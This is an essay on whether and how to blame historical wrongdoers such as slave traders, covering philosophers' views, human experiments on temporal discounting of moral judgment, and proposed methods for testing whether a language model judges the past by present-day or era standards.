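For Fricker, ignorance excuses a person only if the period or culture caused it. A teacher today who cannot see what is wrong with caning is still blameworthy, even if the reason is that he grew up being beaten. Fricker accepts that blameworthiness is therefore partly a matter of luck. She also holds people to any insight they had, so a schoolmaster who saw before most others that caning was brutal, and carried on, is blameworthy, though fear of losing his job might reduce the blame to almost nothing.

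For times of transition, Fricker proposes a milder criticism, "moral-epistemic disappointment". It applies to someone who clings to the old thinking while a better view is spreading but is not yet routine. This failure of imagination is a fault, but it does not deserve blame. Fricker gives no exact threshold. She asks whether it would be enough for one schoolboy, or five, to tell the master that he has no right to beat them, and answers that this is a matter of judgment that depends on historical detail.

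Under these rules, both slave traders acted wrongly, and the trader of 1820 is blameworthy. A trader in 1787, the year Cugoano's book came out, might be disappointing but not blameworthy.

The slave trader of 1700 is harder to judge. The trade was routine, which counts towards an excuse. But Fricker blames Henry VIII for putting Anne Boleyn to death, because people in Tudor England could easily see that it was wrong to kill a wife for being a disappointment. English people in 1700 likewise understood a good deal about the evil of slavery, since they collected money to ransom English sailors from it in North Africa. Excusing the trader requires believing that he could not have applied this understanding to Africans, rather than that he didn't because it would have hurt his business.

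### Is moral ignorance an excuse?

The American philosopher Gideon Rosen would excuse more people than Fricker does. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, a set of notes for a paper, Rosen (1999) gives the example of a walker who strays onto private land after watching for signs in the normal way and missing them. The walker could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence does not require that. He is not to blame, even though he has no right to be there.

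Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, argues that a person who does wrong without knowing that it is wrong is to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing.

Rosen's main case is a lord in ancient Sumer. Rosen writes that everyone there thought it terrible to be a slave, but nobody objected to owning one. The lord buys captives and debtors, forces them to work and separates families. All of this is wrong, but the lord has reflected on morality as much as anyone could expect of him, and it would have taken "a moral genius" to see through a practice that everyone accepted.

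Rosen does not claim that the lord was unable to know better. He compares the case with Fermat's Last Theorem. Any rational being could in principle have proved it, but nobody blames earlier mathematicians for not doing so.

Rosen also considers whether remoteness alone explains the reluctance to blame the lord, as Williams might suggest. He thinks that if explorers found a traditional slaveholding society today, blaming its members would still be a mistake, so the excuse has to come from their innocent ignorance.

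The trader of 1700 resembles the Sumerian lord in some ways, while the trader of 1820 is more like Jefferson, whom Rosen contrasts with the lord. Yet Rosen's principle may excuse even the later trader if he read the abolitionists, considered their arguments carefully and honestly concluded that they were mistaken. Rosen similarly holds that if President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but had weighed the moral reasons scrupulously, he is not to blame. By the end of the notes, Rosen finds it hard to see how ignorance of a moral principle could ever be culpable. If he is right, the later date only makes innocent ignorance less likely. Fricker does not go this far, because she excuses only ignorance that comes from the person's time or culture.

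Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, first points out that not knowing is different from believing something false. Someone who spoons a powder into a friend's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, does not know that it is poison. She is still to blame for the poisoning. A trader in 1820 who suspects that the abolitionists may be right, and sails anyway, is in much the same position. According to Harman, the most that Rosen's argument could support is an excuse for someone who meets four conditions:

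- the person acts on a false belief;
- the act would be permissible if the belief were true;
- the person did not form the belief carelessly;
- the person is not ignorant because ignorance is convenient.

Harman rejects even this limited excuse, because it would clear a man from a Mafia family who sincerely believes he owes nothing to outsiders and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. She proposes that people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions. One way to develop this view is to say that a man who sees nothing wrong in enslaving people cares too little about what slavery does to them, which is a fault however carefully he has reasoned. She considers Rosen's slaveholder, a Hittite in her version, blameworthy, and would say the same of both traders.

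The two philosophers disagree about what can make a person blameworthy. Rosen looks for an earlier occasion when the person knowingly did wrong. Harman thinks indifference to the victims is enough, even if the person was unlucky to grow up where indifference was normal.

### Moody-Adams on preferring not to know

Michele Moody-Adams doubts that the ignorance was innocent. In a 1994 paper, as Wieland summarises it, she argues against the claim that growing up in a culture can make people unable to know that certain acts are wrong. She thinks much of what looks like inability is affected ignorance, in which people choose not to know something that matters morally and that they could easily find out. As Harman explains, she points out that mistaken moral views have often permitted practices that benefited the people who held them.

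The slave trade fits this description well. A trader in 1700 who asked whether his captives had a right to their freedom risked having to give up his income, and the evidence was on his own ship. A trader in 1820 would also have had to ignore a public campaign against the trade.

*Culture and Responsibility*, Benson's reply to Moody-Adams, objects that such things are not always easy to know. Aristotle defended slavery, but not necessarily because he refused to examine it. His aristocratic life may have kept him from seeing the evidence that enslaved people could reason as well as he could. This excuse is better for a London shareholder who never saw a slave ship than for a captain who bargained with African merchants and guarded against revolt by his captives.

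It is also hard to prove that a man who died three centuries ago chose not to know. The fact that he profited is only a reason to suspect it. Two later arguments don't require that choice. Freedman, in *Knowing Better*, holds that people can be culpable for self-serving ignorance they never chose, as long as the facts were ordinarily and easily knowable, because their advantages come at other people's expense. Mason and Wilson, in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, argue that moral ignorance often comes from vice, and that this makes the resulting acts blameworthy even when everyone else is equally ignorant. On either account, the captain of 1700 could be blameworthy even if he never chose to remain ignorant.

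### Levy's dilemma

Anyone who blames the ordinary wrongdoers of the past has to explain how so many people could act so badly, argues Levy (2024), in *Does moral ignorance excuse?*. In a blog post of the same title, Levy takes Colston and the Elizabethan slave trader John Hawkins as examples and considers three explanations:

- They did not know that slavery was wrong, through no fault of their own. Then they have an excuse.
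- They knew, and were worse people than people are now. If wealth, better communication or more trustworthy institutions made later people better, then neither group is responsible for the difference, which again looks like an excuse. If nothing explains the difference, it is a mystery, and a theory should not rest on one.
- They knew, and were no worse than people are now. Then people today would do the same if they could get away with it, and they have no standing to blame anyone for it.

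Levy still condemns what these men did, and he thinks that is reason enough to take down their statues.

The argument about standing is a weaker defence of the traders than the others, because it limits who may blame them but leaves open whether they deserve blame. Even if people today lack the standing to blame them, Cugoano had it in 1787.

A reader of the post suggested that harder circumstances might reduce a person's blame without removing it. Levy agrees that such cases exist, but he takes the public honours given to slave traders as a sign that few people at the time took the wrong of slave trading seriously. He compares the traders to meat-eaters in the middle of the last century, who could have heard the case against eating meat but would not have thought it worth considering.

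That comparison may suit a trader in 1700, but not an Englishman in 1820, who was breaking the law in a business that respectable merchants had left. Levy's puzzle is about ordinary people, and this trader may simply have been one of the bad people found in any period. A trader who sailed from Rio de Janeiro to Angola in the same year broke no law and was still ordinary in Levy's sense, so place matters as well as date.

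### What each position predicts

The table gives the answers for the two English traders. Most are inferences, since these philosophers were usually writing about other cases. Only Temporal Moral Relativism implies that the act itself changed from permissible to wrong between 1700 and 1820. Blame Relativism, Fricker, Rosen and Levy give different reasons for roughly the same conclusion, that both men acted wrongly and the later one is more clearly to blame. Moody-Adams could blame both and still agree that the later trader has less excuse.

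A language model that gave this answer would therefore agree with some respected thinkers, but readers couldn't tell from the answer alone which of these reasons, if any, it reflected. It might only combine today's condemnation of slavery with a common remark about the times.

| Position | Was the act wrong? | Was the trader blameworthy? | Effect of moving the date from 1700 to 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
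| Temporal Moral Relativism | 1700: no. 1820: yes. | 1700: no. 1820: yes, unless he has some other excuse. | Changes the verdict on the act |
| Blame Relativism | Yes, in both years | 1700: no, if he could not reasonably have known. 1820: yes. | Changes blame only |
| Fricker | Yes, in both years | 1700: probably not. 1820: yes. | Changes blame only, with disappointment possible in between |
| Rosen | Yes, in both years | 1700: probably not. 1820: yes, unless he honestly weighed the abolitionists' case and rejected it. | Makes innocent ignorance less likely |
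| Levy | Yes, in both years | 1700: no, or people today have no standing to blame him. 1820: probably yes. | Changes blame only, if the trade was no longer ordinary |
| Moody-Adams | Yes, in both years | Yes in both years, if he preferred not to know | Makes ignorance harder to keep up |
| Harman | Yes, in both years | Yes, in both years | Little or none |
| Ideals Relativism | Can be yes in both years | Leaves this open | May change whether he was admirable |
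| Williams, and Gray in his defence | 1700: probably yes. 1820: yes. The trade was unjust in both years. | Leaves this open | Probably none here; a much earlier date would call for silence, except about justice |

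## How do people today judge wrongdoers from the past?

People tend to judge wrongdoers from the distant past less harshly, though less so when the act was very harmful. Psychologists have tested this by describing an act, changing when it happened, and asking people how bad it was or how much blame the person who did it deserves. Calling a language model lenient or severe about the past requires comparing it with human judgments like these. For example, a model that blames a slave trader of 1700 less than one of 1820 may be judging them as most of its users would.

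### Blame from today back to medieval times

*The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* reports two experiments on when people stop judging past actions by today's moral standards. "Discounting" is an economics term for valuing a reward less the longer one must wait for it, and here it refers to condemning an act less the longer ago it happened.

The experimenters set a range of actions at different dates, from today back to medieval times. In the first experiment, participants assigned less blame the further back an action was set, and were less likely to say that their own moral standards applied. The decline was weaker for very harmful actions, such as sexual assault.

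The second experiment found the same pattern and tested what might explain it. Participants' beliefs about what someone in the past could have known helped explain how much they blamed that person and whether they applied today's standards. The strength of these effects depended on how harmful the wrongdoing was. The preprint of *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* adds that beliefs about what the person could have known explain only part of people's willingness to apply today's standards.

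For blame, this is close to what Fricker and Rosen recommend, but they still call the act wrong. Many participants seem to have gone further and treated ignorance as a reason not to apply their standards at all. Someone who says "my standards don't apply to the year 1300" has not judged the act. A model that went from excusing a person to withdrawing the standard would be reasoning as these participants seem to have done. It would also be confused, unless it had a separate argument, like Williams's, for not judging remote societies.

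The results don't show how people would judge a slave trader. Their blame should fade slowly over time because slavery did enormous harm, but it should fade faster if they believe that a merchant in 1700 could not have known better. Only an experiment on slavery would show which effect is stronger.

### The same test in seven societies

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) looked for a similar effect by interviewing 237 adults with very different ways of life. Some belonged to the Tsimane' and Shuar, indigenous South American groups who hunt, fish and grow crops. Others lived in rural communities in Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, in a village in western Ukraine, or in two Californian cities.

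The interviewers read out seven short stories in which a man does something plainly wrong. In one he steals a stranger's money, in another he beats his wife without provocation, and in a third he rapes a woman he does not know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it three more times, always supposing first that a local authority figure had called the act "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened far away in another society.

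In all seven societies, people on the whole rated the acts less bad when they had happened long ago, and also when they had happened far away. An authority's approval had a clear effect in only four of the societies. The Ukrainian villagers softened their ratings strongly and the Fijians much less, with the Californians in between. Participants still generally called the acts bad.

Fessler and colleagues explain this by evolution. Condemning people takes effort and can make enemies, and it improves a person's reputation mainly when the neighbours care about the offence. People gain little by denouncing a thief who died centuries ago. Fessler's team therefore expects the feelings behind condemnation to respond most strongly to what is near and recent, a pattern they call moral parochialism. A rival view, going back to the psychologist Turiel, is that adults take rules about harm, rights and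 justice to hold for everyone at all times.

However, the question that participants answered is ambiguous. Someone asked how bad it was that a man beat his wife long ago may answer on behalf of the people who lived then, which would be an era report rather than a milder verdict. Fessler and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude this, but think it unlikely. People often believe that morals have declined, so participants speaking for their ancestors should have given harsher ratings. The ratings also fell by different amounts for different stories, which Fessler and colleagues would not expect if participants were only imagining the outlook of another time.

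Neither reply is very strong. A person can believe that people used to behave better and also that they considered wife-beating a minor wrong. The same person may also think that earlier generations took theft very seriously, and then the ratings would fall unevenly. A question put to a model in this form has the same fault unless it specifies whose view the model should give.

### What the dispute over the data is about

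Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, analysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted how many answers changed when the act moved to the distant past. Depending on the society, between 77% and 97% of the answers that had started as "bad" or "extremely bad" stayed in one of those two categories. Piazza and Sousa doubt that a step from "extremely bad" to "bad" means much, but even if it counts as softening, between 56% and 81% of answers did not soften. They conclude that most people treat injustice as wrong whenever it happens.

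In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied that they had predicted only that people would condemn old crimes less, not that they would stop condemning them. Many participants will repeat their first rating, if only to look consistent, so it is more useful to compare those who softened their rating with those who made it harsher. For acts in the distant past, more than nine times as many participants softened. When Fessler and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories, as their critics preferred, the general pattern held in six of the seven societies. They also pointed out that their scale had only two grades of "bad", so anyone who began at the milder grade could soften only by no longer condemning the act.

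Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the average judgment softens when a minority of people soften theirs and few become harsher. The unweighted average of Piazza and Sousa's figures for the seven societies implies that about 29% of answers softened when the act was set in the past. If harsher answers were a ninth as common, they made up about 3%, and roughly two-thirds of answers stayed the same. Piazza and Sousa's own count of harsher answers is higher, but it pools all three suppositions and leaves out answers that stopped condemning the act.

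A model that softened every answer slightly could match these participants' average and still resemble very few of them.

In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a finer, nine-point scale, on which 1 means extremely bad and 5 means neither good nor bad. They interviewed 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles and varied the order of the suppositions. They asked for the first rating "in your personal view", which at least discourages participants from reporting the era's standards instead of their own.

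| City | Average rating, act in the present | Average rating, act long ago |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.98 | 2.31 |
| Seoul | 2.01 | 2.64 |

Both groups still placed the old acts well on the bad side. Holbrook and colleagues report the size of the effect as partial eta squared, which is

*η*ₚ² = *SS*(effect) / (*SS*(effect) + *SS*(error))

Here *SS*(effect) is the variation in ratings associated with the change of date, and *SS*(error) is the unexplained variation. Across both cities the value was 0.31, which psychologists usually call large. This means the shift was large compared with the differences in how individuals shifted, but a shift like this can still be small on the rating scale. In Los Angeles the average moved by only a third of a point.

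Holbrook and colleagues left out the story about rape to spare participants distress. *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* found weaker discounting for sexual assault, so people may soften less towards the gravest acts than these averages suggest.

Later work gives Piazza and Sousa some support. *Folk Moral Objectivism* describes experiments in which participants very often treated a harmful act as objectively wrong when it involved injustice, and much less often when it did not. The results indicate that people extend this judgment beyond their own society.

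That is compatible with a fall in blame. Fessler's question, "How good or bad is what he did?", gives participants one scale for both wrongness and blame, so some may have rated the act and others the man. The experiments on temporal discounting measured blame, so they are better evidence of how far people excuse past wrongdoers than of how wrong people think the acts were.

### Old tweets and the politics of the judge

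People also discount blame over much shorter periods. Dawson, Williams and Wilson (2023), in *A Tale of Two Tweets*, ran three experiments with 2,296 Americans in total. Participants read about an invented soccer player whose old racist tweets had resurfaced. He had posted them two or seven years earlier, at age 16 or 28, and they insulted either Black people or white people. The third experiment added tweets that were offensive but named no race.

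One seven-point measure combined several questions about consequences, such as whether his employer should punish him and whether he should apologise or resign. In the third and largest experiment, it averaged about 4.2 for tweets two years old and 3.7 for tweets seven years old. Participants were also more forgiving if he had been 16 at the time. The age of the tweets had a similar effect in the other two experiments, although in the second it did not significantly change ratings of his moral character.

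In the third experiment, liberals gave the anti-Black tweets an average rating of 5.2 and conservatives 3.6, a gap about three times as large as the effect of those five years. The two groups rated the anti-white tweets almost the same, though conservatives judged these more harshly than the anti-Black ones.

Politics also influenced how long ago the tweets felt. On a scale from 0 (very recent) to 100 (very long ago), liberals placed the anti-Black tweets at 30 and the anti-white tweets at 45. Conservatives placed them at 47 and 39 respectively, although the actual dates were the same. Liberals who had just read the anti-Black tweets were also less inclined to agree that, in general, judgment should depend on how much time has passed. So people conclude that "it was a long time ago" partly because they already want to forgive. The same could happen with Jefferson or Churchill, who also divide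 people politically, but Dawson and colleagues did not test historical figures.

Dawson and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds about Davis. In the third experiment, participants said an apology made before the tweets came to light would have made them more charitable, by an average of 1.4 on a scale from −2 (much harsher) to 2 (much more charitable). If he had emphasised that social norms were different at the time, they would have judged him more harshly, by about half a point. Perhaps this sounded like an evasion because he had an interest in being excused. The same defence is often made for the dead, and people might respond differently when a historian or a chatbot makes it for Jefferson, since neither has that interest.

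Another reason for caution in moving from Davis to Jefferson is that a person can grow up and regret what he did over seven years, so the passing of time is evidence about his character today. Jefferson died in 1826, so any allowance for him has to be based on the conditions in which he lived.

### How history educators test for presentism

History educators want pupils to explain past actions from the circumstances and beliefs of the time, a skill they call historical perspective taking. Hartmann and Hasselhorn (2008), in *Historical perspective taking*, made a standardised test of it. Pupils read about a young man deciding how to vote in the last years of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended when Hitler took power in 1933. They then rate how well various statements fit his situation. The statements are of three types, illustrated here with invented examples:

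- A present-oriented statement uses today's knowledge and values: "He would never vote for the Nazis, because they started a world war."
- A statement about the man's role stays with his personal position: "He wants to help his father's business, so he will choose whoever promises to do that."
- A contextualising statement connects his choice with the period: "Unemployment is so high that many people have lost faith in the governing parties."

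A pupil who favours the first type and rejects the last is understanding the past in present-day terms. The statements about his role are harder to interpret. A pupil may choose them because they fit the period, or only because anyone can imagine wanting to help their father.

Hartmann, Sauer and Hasselhorn (2009), in *Perspektivenübernahme als Kompetenz für den Geschichtsunterricht*, discuss weaknesses in the test's reliability and validity, and how its results depend on context. A pupil who has just studied Weimar for a term may do well on this scenario and badly on one about the Inquisition. A pupil's rating also doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so later researchers have had pupils think aloud while taking the test.

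A language model would need a different version of the test. Its training text probably includes discussions of the original, so the scenarios would have to be new, and they should come from many periods. Nazism is a poor subject because developers train models to be careful about it. A low rating for a statement that makes a Nazi vote understandable could reflect this caution rather than presentism.

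Contextualising statements also tend to sound like a textbook, and a model might prefer them for that reason alone. A better version of the test would include false statements that sound equally scholarly, such as one that places the hyperinflation of 1923 in 1932. It also shouldn't give credit for the idea that circumstances made voting for the Nazis inevitable, since the Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Because researchers estimate reliability from differences among many pupils, they would need another method for a single model, such as asking it the same question in many wordings.

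Even then the test would measure understanding and not moral judgment, so researchers would have to ask about wrongness and blame separately.

### Should a model discount as people do?

A model whose blame fell with distance exactly as people's does would be humanlike, but not necessarily correct. Whether people are right to blame distant wrongdoers less depends on why they do it. If they think the wrongdoer could not have known better, they have a reason that many philosophers accept, and a model could also take into account what people of the period knew. If old crimes simply trouble people less, as Fessler and colleagues believe, that explains the milder judgment but does not justify it, and neither does political sympathy. Beliefs about what wrongdoers could have known explain only part of the human pattern, so a model that copied all of it would probably copy some bias too.

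A developer who still wanted a model to match human judgments would have to choose whose judgments to match. People in Seoul softened their judgments nearly twice as much as people in Los Angeles, and American liberals and conservatives disagreed about the same seven-year-old tweets. If Harman is right that moral ignorance is no excuse, a model that made no allowance for it would be more accurate than any of these groups.

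## How can a verdict by today's standards be told apart from one by the era's standards?

A single verdict rarely shows which standard a model used. If a model condemns an innkeeper who killed a guest for his purse in 1300, it could be using either standard, because the killing was wrong by both. Only cases where the two standards lead to different verdicts help tell them apart.

In most of the familiar cases where the two standards differ, the era's standard is the milder one. Many people once accepted slaveholding, the beating of pupils and the burning of heretics, and nearly everyone now condemns them. A model that judges these practices mildly may be applying the era's standard, or it may be lenient towards anyone who lived long ago. The same doubt applies to the ratings that Fessler and colleagues collected in seven societies, because the main analysis covered only acts that participants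 had first rated as bad.

A test therefore also needs practices that people once condemned and now accept. In 1300, for example, the Church condemned lending money at interest as usury, although Italian bankers made their living from it. Today few people object to a loan at a modest rate. Judging a moneylender of 1300 by his era's standards makes him look worse, while leniency makes him look better. Marrying a dead wife's sister, which English law forbade until 1907, would also work as a test case.

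### A simple model of the verdict

Suppose that every practice has a severity score from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong). Let *P* be its score by the present standard, *E* its score by the era standard, and *V* the language model's verdict on a past case. Then

*V* = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *E* − *d*

The weight on the era standard, *w*, runs from 0 (only today's norms count) to 1 (only the era's norms count). The term *d* is general leniency towards the past, which lowers every score by the same amount. All the numbers in this table are invented.

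| Practice | Present standard (*P*) | Era standard (*E*) | Model's verdict (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholding in 1790 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Lending at interest in 1300 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Murder for gain in 1300 | 9 | 9 | 8, if the formula holds |

Slaveholding gives 9 − 7*w* − *d* = 7, so 7*w* + *d* = 2. Lending gives 1 + 7*w* − *d* = 1, so 7*w* = *d*. Solving the two equations gives *w* = 1/7 and *d* = 1. A researcher who ignored leniency (*d* = 0) and asked about only one of the practices would have got the wrong weight. Slaveholding alone would have given *w* = 2/7, twice the correct weight, and lending alone would have given *w* = 0, leading the researcher to conclude that the era standard played no part.

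Murder provides a check on the formula because the two standards agree on it. The value of *w* therefore has no effect, and the formula predicts 9 − 1 = 8. If the model gave the murderer a 9, its leniency would not apply to every case and the formula would not fit.

With many cases it is easier to rearrange the formula as

*V* − *P* = *w* × (*E* − *P*) − *d*

This is a straight line with slope *w*, so a researcher can estimate *w* by regression. If all the cases resemble slaveholding, the points cluster at one end, and lines with very different slopes fit them about equally well.

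A weight of 1/7 can also come from a model that switches between the two standards instead of blending them. Suppose it applies today's standard in six answers out of seven and the era's in the seventh, always with one point of leniency. The slaveholder would score 8 six times and 1 once, which averages 7. The moneylender would score 0 six times and 7 once, which averages 1. A model that gave the slaveholder 7 and the moneylender 1 every time would have the same averages, so researchers have to repeat each question and look at the spread of the answers to tell the two models apart.

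*d* probably differs between acts. *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* found that people discount the gravest acts less, and a model might do the same. The checks should therefore include a minor act that both periods condemned, such as petty theft, as well as murder. Leniency could also be negative. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* reviews studies in which people judged distant wrongs more strongly and blamed them on a selfish character more than on circumstances.

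The era scores are the hardest to obtain, because most past eras had no opinion polls. Even for models meant to represent views from before 1930, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) had to use surveys from 1935 or later as a stand-in. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) instead estimates past attitudes to slavery from the writing of each period. Errors in the era scores carry over into *w*. If the right era score for slaveholding were 5, perhaps because enslaved people's views were counted too, the same two verdicts would give a *w* of about 0.18 instead of 0.14, and a *d* of about 1.3.

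### Changing only the date

A date-swap test changes only the period in which an act is set. For example, a merchant in Florence lends a neighbour a month's wages for a year at 5% interest. One version takes place in 1300 and the other in 2026.

The present-day version supplies the model's own *P*, so the researcher doesn't have to borrow one from a survey of people, who may be less strict about moneylending than the model is. The difference between the two verdicts is *w* × (*E* − *P*) − *d*. With the invented numbers, it is −2 for slaveholding, −1 for murder and 0 for lending. The zero is misleading because the era standard raises the verdict on the moneylender by a point and leniency lowers it by a point, yet a model that ignored the date would produce the same result.

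Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same kind of design for features other than the date. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, kept the possible actions fixed, and changed one thing in the description, such as turning strangers into family. They measured

shift = *p*(break the rule, changed version) − *p*(break the rule, original version)

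Each probability *p* came from 60 answers, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. Most of the 22 models more often favored breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

How strictly a model judged the original dilemmas did not predict how much its judgments shifted when the dilemmas were changed. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Models that agreed with these people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. The survey was small, and no version of the dilemmas varied the date. But if changing the date works like changing the other features, a model's agreement with present-day opinion is weak evidence of how it will judge conduct in the year 1300.

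A verdict can also change just because the wording changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

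A date-swap test could also include a change of date too small to matter, as a further baseline that Yang and colleagues did not need. Moving the moneylender from 1300 to 1310 is the same kind of edit, but moral opinion hardly changed in those ten years. The model's verdict should shift clearly more when the date moves from 1300 to 2026.

Counting changed answers also misses smaller movements. If the probability that a model calls slaveholding wrong falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its usual answer is still "wrong". Yang and colleagues found that measures based on these probabilities detect effects much better. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *A* and *B* be the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, and let *M* be their average. Then

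*JSD* = ½ Σ *A* log(*A*/*M*) + ½ Σ *B* log(*B*/*M*)

where the sums run over the possible answers. The divergence is zero if nothing changes and grows as the probabilities move apart. It has no sign, however, so a date-swap test also needs the plain difference between the verdicts. A model that followed the era standard would become milder about slaveholding and harsher about lending.

The story also has to be told the same way for both dates. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged the unedited posts more than once. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. If the case set in 1300 read like a chronicle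 and the case set in 2026 like a personal confession, the verdicts could differ because of the point of view as well as the date.

### What else changes with the date

A date also implies many things that the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem with prices. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate a shopper deciding whether to buy a product at various prices. Raising the price also raised the model's estimates of what competing products cost and what the shopper had paid last time. Its simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, while those of about a thousand real people fell steadily.

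A model's verdict may change with the date because the harm or the law differs, even if the model applies the same moral norms to both versions. With moneylending, it may assume that a neighbour who borrows in 1300 needs bread after a bad harvest, and that one who borrows in 2026 wants a car. Virginia law protected slaveholding in 1790, but anyone who holds slaves today is committing a crime, usually in secret.

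Researchers can look for such assumptions by asking the model to fill in the gaps, as Gui and Toubia did. Here they could ask why the neighbour borrowed and what happens if he can't repay. If the answers change with the date, they can state these details in both versions of the prompt.

Adding details can also distort a model's answers, though. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more, which is not how people shop. A prompt that stresses that the borrower was well off could likewise lead the model to treat his wealth as the main issue.

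Gui and Toubia prefer to explain the experiment in the prompt, such as by stating that the price was random. This reduced the models' errors by 1% to more than 60%, but the explanation may not account for all of the reduction, because the revised prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer instead of playing the customer. The explanation could also distort moral verdicts, since a model told that only the date varies may try to be consistent, which it would have no reason to do for a user who mentions only one date. It would be sensible to run the test both with and without the explanation.

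What a person could have known also depends on the era, and models appear to weigh this heavily. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, some in more than one mode, on the case of a patient whose drinking, smoking or drug use may have ruined his kidneys. The models held him much less responsible if he had no easy way to learn of the risk and most people around him were also unaware of it. Human participants' answers hardly changed.

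A model might therefore blame a slave trader in 1700 less than one in 1820 because it assumes the earlier trader knew less. Today's standard can allow that excuse without any appeal to the era's norms, but the formula would count it as leniency. This could even distort *w* if people in the slaveholding cases had less chance to know better than people in the lending cases.

A researcher can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of date by writing four versions, in which each trader either has or hasn't read the arguments against the trade. If the verdict still changes with the date when both traders have read the arguments, their knowledge of those arguments can't be the reason. The analogy with the kidney patients is imperfect because they lacked a medical fact while the trader lacked a moral insight, and Harman would excuse only the patients.

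### Asking about the act, the person and the era

The question "Was he wrong?" can refer to the act, to the person's guilt or to the opinion of his time. A test should ask about these separately:

- **Wrongness:** In your own view, how wrong was it to do this?
- **Blameworthiness:** How much blame does he deserve for it?
- **Era report:** How wrong would most free adults in his town have thought it at the time?

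Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews evidence that people treat wrongness and blame differently. When they blame someone, they also consider the outcome and whether the person could have prevented it. In experiments that varied the outcome, blame changed more than wrongness. Other studies found that participants rated acts as wrong, forbidden and blameworthy to almost the same degree. Malle suspects that the format of the questions hid the difference, because every item used a rating scale and concerned an act already done. So if a model gives the same number for wrongness and blame, researchers should try another format before they conclude that the model can't distinguish the two.

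The choice of moral vocabulary can affect the verdict. In one experiment that Malle describes, people rated a theft of clothing as more or less *bad* depending on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but they rated it equally *wrong*. "Bad" is therefore a poor word for a test about distant people. "Permissible" is also risky, because a model could take it to mean "legal in 1300".

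"Responsible" has so many meanings, from causing something to deserving blame for it, that psychologists have largely stopped using the word. For a similar reason, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate tasks for responsibility and blame. In the kidney cases, Hosseini and colleagues found that models and people gave nearly the same average rating for how responsible the patient was for his habits (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But the models were much less likely than people to say that he was at fault for not getting a kidney.

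*Time Machine Experiments* gives rules for choosing questions about past morals. It leaves out questions about whether things are getting better or worse, and questions about what people do, since someone may skip church and still think people should go. It also avoids moral vocabulary in its wording. It replaces "the birth control movement", a phrase from a 1936 survey, with a description of married couples limiting the number of their children. By the same rule, a question about moneylending should not use the word "usury", which already implies the loan was wrong.

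Researchers need the model's era report to interpret its verdict. Suppose a model scores slaveholding in 1790 at 8, and also reports that most free Virginians of the time would have given it an 8. That report is wrong, but the model may still be applying what it represents as the era's standard, so slaveholding is not a diverging case for this model. Researchers can guard against this by estimating *w* a second time, with the model's own era report in place of *E*, and comparing the two estimates. They should ask for the report in a separate conversation so that it doesn't influence the verdict.

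### A conformist and a dissenter of the same date

Comparing two people from the same year offers another way to remove leniency. Imagine two Virginians in 1790, one who holds people in slavery, as his neighbours do, and one who helps enslaved people to escape. Suppose the slaveholder again scores 9 today and 2 in his own era, and the helper scores 1 today and 8 in his own era, since slaveholders saw such help as theft. These scores are invented too. Subtracting the helper's verdict from the slaveholder's gives

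*V*(slaveholder) − *V*(helper) = (1 − *w*) × (9 − 1) + *w* × (2 − 8) = 8 − 14*w*

Leniency applies to both men, so *d* cancels out of the difference between them. A model that used only today's standard would show a difference of 8, and one that used only the era standard would show −6. With a weight of *w* = 1/7 on the era standard, the difference is 6.

Because the helper broke the law, a harsh verdict could come from a general dislike of lawbreaking. Of the 22 models that Sauter and Schirmer tested, 19 tended to keep to the rules in the original dilemmas. A dissenter who stayed within the law, such as a preacher who spoke against slavery, would be a better choice.

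The prompt may also need to say what the neighbours thought, which can influence a model's verdict on a historical or present-day case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that telling models other people blamed the narrator made the models blame the narrator more. If a prompt says that the planter's neighbours approved, the researcher should add the same sentence to a present-day case. A similar effect in both would suggest that the model goes along with whatever majority the prompt mentions.

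### Famous names and memorised verdicts

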